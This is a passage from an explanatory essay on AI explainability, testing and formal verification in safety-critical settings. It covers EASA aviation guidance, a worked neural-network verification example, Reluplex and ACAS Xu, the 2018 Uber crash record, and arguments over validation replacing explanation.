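The comparison with judges also overlooks that a judge who gives a reason in one case is expected to follow it in the next, and that a higher court can reverse a judgment whose reasons don't hold up. A model isn't bound by a justification that someone else writes for it, and in the dilemma about the swerving car, GPT-5.2 didn't follow even its own. Górski suggests that language models could draft the justifications, with a layer of expert rules to guard against invented facts. Those rules might keep the text consistent with the law and the case file, but they wouldn't ensure that it matches the model's score.

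A refused applicant seems to need an accurate statement of the basis for the decision, then a defence of it. If the applicant had a late payment and low savings, the lender would state that it counted the two together, and that either savings of £5,000 or a clean record would have changed the result. It would then give evidence that people in that position default often enough to warrant the larger penalty. The applicant needs the statement to spot a payment wrongly recorded as late, and the evidence to argue that the penalty is too harsh.

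## Testing and proof as alternatives to explanation in safety-critical uses

A refused applicant can study a lender's letter for weeks, but a pilot whose aircraft is closing on another may have only seconds, so even a faithful explanation is useless if it takes half a minute to read. The regulator who decides whether the aircraft can carry an AI system has more time, but needs to know how the system behaves across every combination of speed, distance and weather the manufacturer wants approved. An explanation of one output covers only one of those combinations.

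Aviation regulators rely on traceability for ordinary software. Under the standard DO-178C, engineers link every requirement to the code that fulfils it, and every piece of code to a requirement. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes why this fails for neural networks. A training program sets the weights, and no requirement specifies any of them. Even when a network with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same input, nobody can point to the weights that implement "never turn towards the other aircraft".

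### Explanations for engineers and for pilots

In a concept paper of March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes explanations by who needs them. Engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators need "development and post-ops" explanations, which help them link inputs to outputs, find bias left over from training and rule out unintended behaviour. These explanations can describe the whole model or a single output, and EASA suggests heat maps, among other methods. Pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers need "operational" explanations, which give them clear information at the right moment to judge whether a particular decision is appropriate.

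How much explanation a pilot needs depends on how much the pilot still decides. In EASA's examples, a display that highlights nearby traffic needs no new kind of explanation. A virtual co-pilot has to explain enough for the human pilot to negotiate with it, and its designers have to weigh extra detail against the effort the pilot needs to absorb it. A fully autonomous aircraft has no pilot, so EASA asks for no operational explanation, though engineers and investigators still need explanations.

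EASA considers explanations impractical without prior evidence that the system performs as intended. The manufacturer has to check that small disturbances such as sensor noise don't disrupt the outputs, that the system still works in snow or fog, and that turning the trained network into flight software hasn't changed its behaviour. The Dutch probation service's OxRec failed at the equivalent of this last step, because its software didn't match the published formula.

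EASA is now turning its guidance into rules. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had not yet responded to the public comments in September 2026, and that a second proposal will apply the general standards to individual areas of aviation. In a summary for Asian and Pacific regulators that month, EASA (2026) kept the principle that the level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context. EASA (2026) had released a newer draft of the concept paper in June, extending the guidance to systems whose human user may be remote or absent.

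According to EASA's statements in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system's task can be and bars safety-related systems from learning while in service. The ban on learning protects the test evidence, because retraining can make a test result out of date, just as it can a lender's advice. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants more than these limits and told Halldale that systems whose processing nobody can understand or track are unsuitable for safety-critical aviation.

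In a small study reported in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to think aloud while two AI agents directed simulated traffic. For a selected aircraft, the display marked the others that constrained the agent's choices. This let the controllers diagnose a mistake by Hawk, the simpler agent, which had treated one aircraft as at risk of catching up with another although their speeds differed by only 12 knots. The second agent, Falcon, also showed its complete plans, which were useful but took more effort to interpret.

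The controllers judged each agent by the standards of good controlling, and became more negative about it when it repeatedly made poor decisions. Seeing what an agent was doing was not enough for them to trust it. The findings are preliminary, and the controllers were watching the agents, not handling live traffic with them.

### Proving that no permitted input breaks a rule

Testing alone can't settle how a system behaves over all permitted inputs, because no finite set of tests covers them, as *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out. Formal verification can settle it for some networks. An engineer states a rule and the range of inputs for which it must hold, and a program called a solver looks for an input in that range that breaks the rule. If the solver finishes, it has either found one or proved that none exists. A common rule is that small changes to an input x must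 not alter the output:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within a distance ε of x

Any input that breaks this rule is a counterfactual, so a proof establishes that none exists within ε. (The logic-based explanations described earlier depend on the same kind of proof.)

A toy braking network shows how this works. Let v be a car's speed in tens of metres per second and g the gap to an obstacle in tens of metres. The network computes

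score = 2 × max(0, v − g) − max(0, v + g − 4) + 0.5

and the car brakes if the score is above zero. Each "max" is a ReLU, a common type of network unit that passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

Suppose the car must always brake at speeds of 20 to 30 metres per second when the gap is 10 to 20 metres, so v runs from 2 to 3 and g from 1 to 2. A quick check takes the worst value of each unit separately. The first can be as low as 0 and the second as high as 1, so the score might be −0.5, which would mean no braking. But these values never occur together, because the first unit is 0 only when v is 2 and the second is 1 only when v is 3.

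The solver therefore splits the problem into cases. The first unit's input is never negative in this range. When the second unit gives zero, the score is 2(v − g) + 0.5, which is at least 0.5. When it gives a positive number, the score is v − 3g + 4.5, which is also at least 0.5. So the car always brakes in this range, and the proof covers infinitely many combinations of speed and gap. If the engineer extends the rule to gaps of 30 metres, the solver finds a counterexample. At a speed of 20 metres per second and a gap of 30 metres, the score is −0.5 and the car doesn't brake.

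Two units have four on-off combinations, and each extra unit doubles the number. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) describes this growth as the main limit on such solvers. The solver that Katz and colleagues introduced in *Reluplex* (2017) reduces the problem. It first solves the network's weighted sums, which is easy, and lets some units break the "max" rule. It then repairs those units step by step and splits one into cases only if it has to. According to *DeepSafe* (2017), it can often ignore many of the units.

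Katz and colleagues tested their verification method on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The prototype used 45 neural networks in place of a lookup table of about two gigabytes. Each network uses the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft to score five possible pieces of advice: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict". The researchers checked ten rules, including one that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching.

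Each network had only 300 units and about 13,000 weights, but those units have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ on-off combinations. The solver still proved that many of the rules held, and it found inputs that broke others. The networks were ten times larger than any that earlier methods could analyse.

Newer solvers can handle much larger networks if the permitted changes to the input are small. The 2025 problems for VNN-COMP, an annual competition for these solvers, included the ACAS Xu networks and VGG-16, an image-recognition network with about 138 million weights. For VGG-16, solvers check whether slight changes to pixels can alter the label, a much narrower question than how an aircraft system behaves over its whole range of speeds and distances. Researchers are still extending older solvers to new types of network, as *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) does for convolutional networks. The largest language models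 have thousands of times as many weights as VGG-16.

A proof also covers only the rule someone wrote down. An engineer can define "close" and "straight ahead" in numbers, but nobody can specify every combination of pixels that shows a pedestrian. So for cameras, engineers usually prove that small changes to particular pictures don't alter the label. A network that mislabels a picture can still pass if it gives the same wrong label to every altered version. The proof also takes the sensor readings as given and typically assumes exact arithmetic, although the aircraft's computer rounds numbers.

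### What the record of a fatal crash explained

After an accident, investigators need to know why a system behaved as it did in that case. In its concept paper, EASA asks for recordings, kept on board in memory that survives a crash, that let investigators reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs.

A driving accident shows how much such a record can explain. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car had stored how its software classified her at each moment, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published the sequence in 2019.

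| Seconds before impact | State of the software |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | detects an object and labels it a vehicle |
| 5.2 | labels it "other" and treats it as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | labels it a bicycle |
| 1.5 | labels it "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | labels it a bicycle in the car's path, and starts a one-second delay |
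| 0.2 | ends the delay, begins to slow the car and sounds a warning |

This record and the software's design explained most of the system's failure. The software discarded the object's earlier positions whenever the label changed, so it couldn't detect that the pedestrian was crossing the road. Its designers hadn't provided for pedestrians who cross away from a marked crossing. They had added the one-second delay to stop the car braking hard for false alarms, and the delay used up most of the remaining time.

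Uber later changed these parts of the software and replayed the sensor data from the crash. It told the NTSB that the new version recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and would have started braking more than four seconds before that impact. The replay is a kind of counterfactual explanation, except that it changes the software instead of the input.

The record did not show what in the sensor data led the software to classify a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle. An attribution might have suggested an answer, but the investigators could identify the design faults without one. One fault was that the software discarded an object's past positions whenever its label changed, which was dangerous regardless of what caused the changes.

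Investigators couldn't explain the whole accident from the software's internal states either. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver looking at a phone, and that Uber's poor safety management contributed. Investigators learned about both from other evidence, including a camera inside the car and the company's procedures.

### Should validation replace explanation?

Some researchers think nobody needs to know how a system works if tests show that it does. The philosopher Alex John London makes this case for medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies moods. They had good reason to use both because the drugs worked.

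A convincing explanation can also support a harmful treatment. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart-attack patients drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats because these heartbeats are a warning of sudden death. A trial then found that patients on two of these drugs died more often than patients on a placebo.

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) applies a similar argument to explanations for individual patients. A heat map may show which part of an X-ray mattered, but doctors still have to guess what the network detected there, and they tend to assume it was what they would have looked for themselves. The paper recommends thorough validation, including at hospitals that didn't supply the training data, and keeping explanations mainly for developers and auditors. The experiments with clinicians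 described earlier broadly support this position.

Afroogh and colleagues want research to move from post hoc explanation to verification. They use "verification" to mean that qualified experts test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, without claiming anything about its internal workings. The term does not refer to a solver's proof here. They distinguish trust, a feeling of confidence, from reliance, which can rest on consistent performance alone. The air traffic controllers partly fit this account. They judged the agents by performance, but seeing which aircraft an agent treated as relevant helped them judge it.

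*Explainable AI* (2026) instead proposes using attributions in certification, to check whether a model relies on physically meaningful features or on spurious correlations. The watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues casts doubt on this plan, because its heat maps were so prone to false alarms that certifiers using a similar tool would reject sound models too.

The case for validation therefore seems right when deciding whether to put a system into use, but validation takes an enormous amount of testing when failures are rare. If a system completes n independent trials without failing, we can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 3/n of the time. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied this to the US rate of about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death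 to show that they were at least as safe, which would take a fleet of 100 more than 12 years of driving day and night. Larger fleets can do it sooner, but a major change to the software weakens the evidence from earlier miles.

The calculation also assumes that future journeys will resemble the tested ones. If cars rarely meet people pushing bicycles across dark roads during test drives, the tests reveal little about how the cars will respond to them. Ordinary tests would also have missed the asthma fault in the pneumonia data. It was discovered through a readable model, so the case is stronger evidence for interpretable models than for heat maps. Post hoc explanations have the smaller role of suggesting what to test next, as the heat maps of the COVID-19 networks did.

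Sometimes the outcomes needed for validation don't exist. A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. If its model wrongly refuses everyone who has recently moved house, the lender's own records will contain no repayments from such people to show the mistake. Someone who can see the rule can at least question it, and the lender could then approve a few of these applicants to test it.

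Even a perfectly validated model doesn't show a refused applicant why they were refused. If a lender showed that its model was right about 98 applicants in 100, that figure wouldn't reveal that the lender had mistakenly recorded one applicant's payment as late. The comparison with aspirin fails here because a patient can decline a pill, while the applicant has to live with somebody else's decision and so is owed a reason they can check and dispute.

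The same is true of people whom a system injures. Herzberg's family could not have learned from a company's record of safe miles why the car failed to brake for her. The NTSB could tell them much of the reason without a heat map, because the car had stored the changing labels its software assigned to her, and Uber's engineers could say what the software did with each one.
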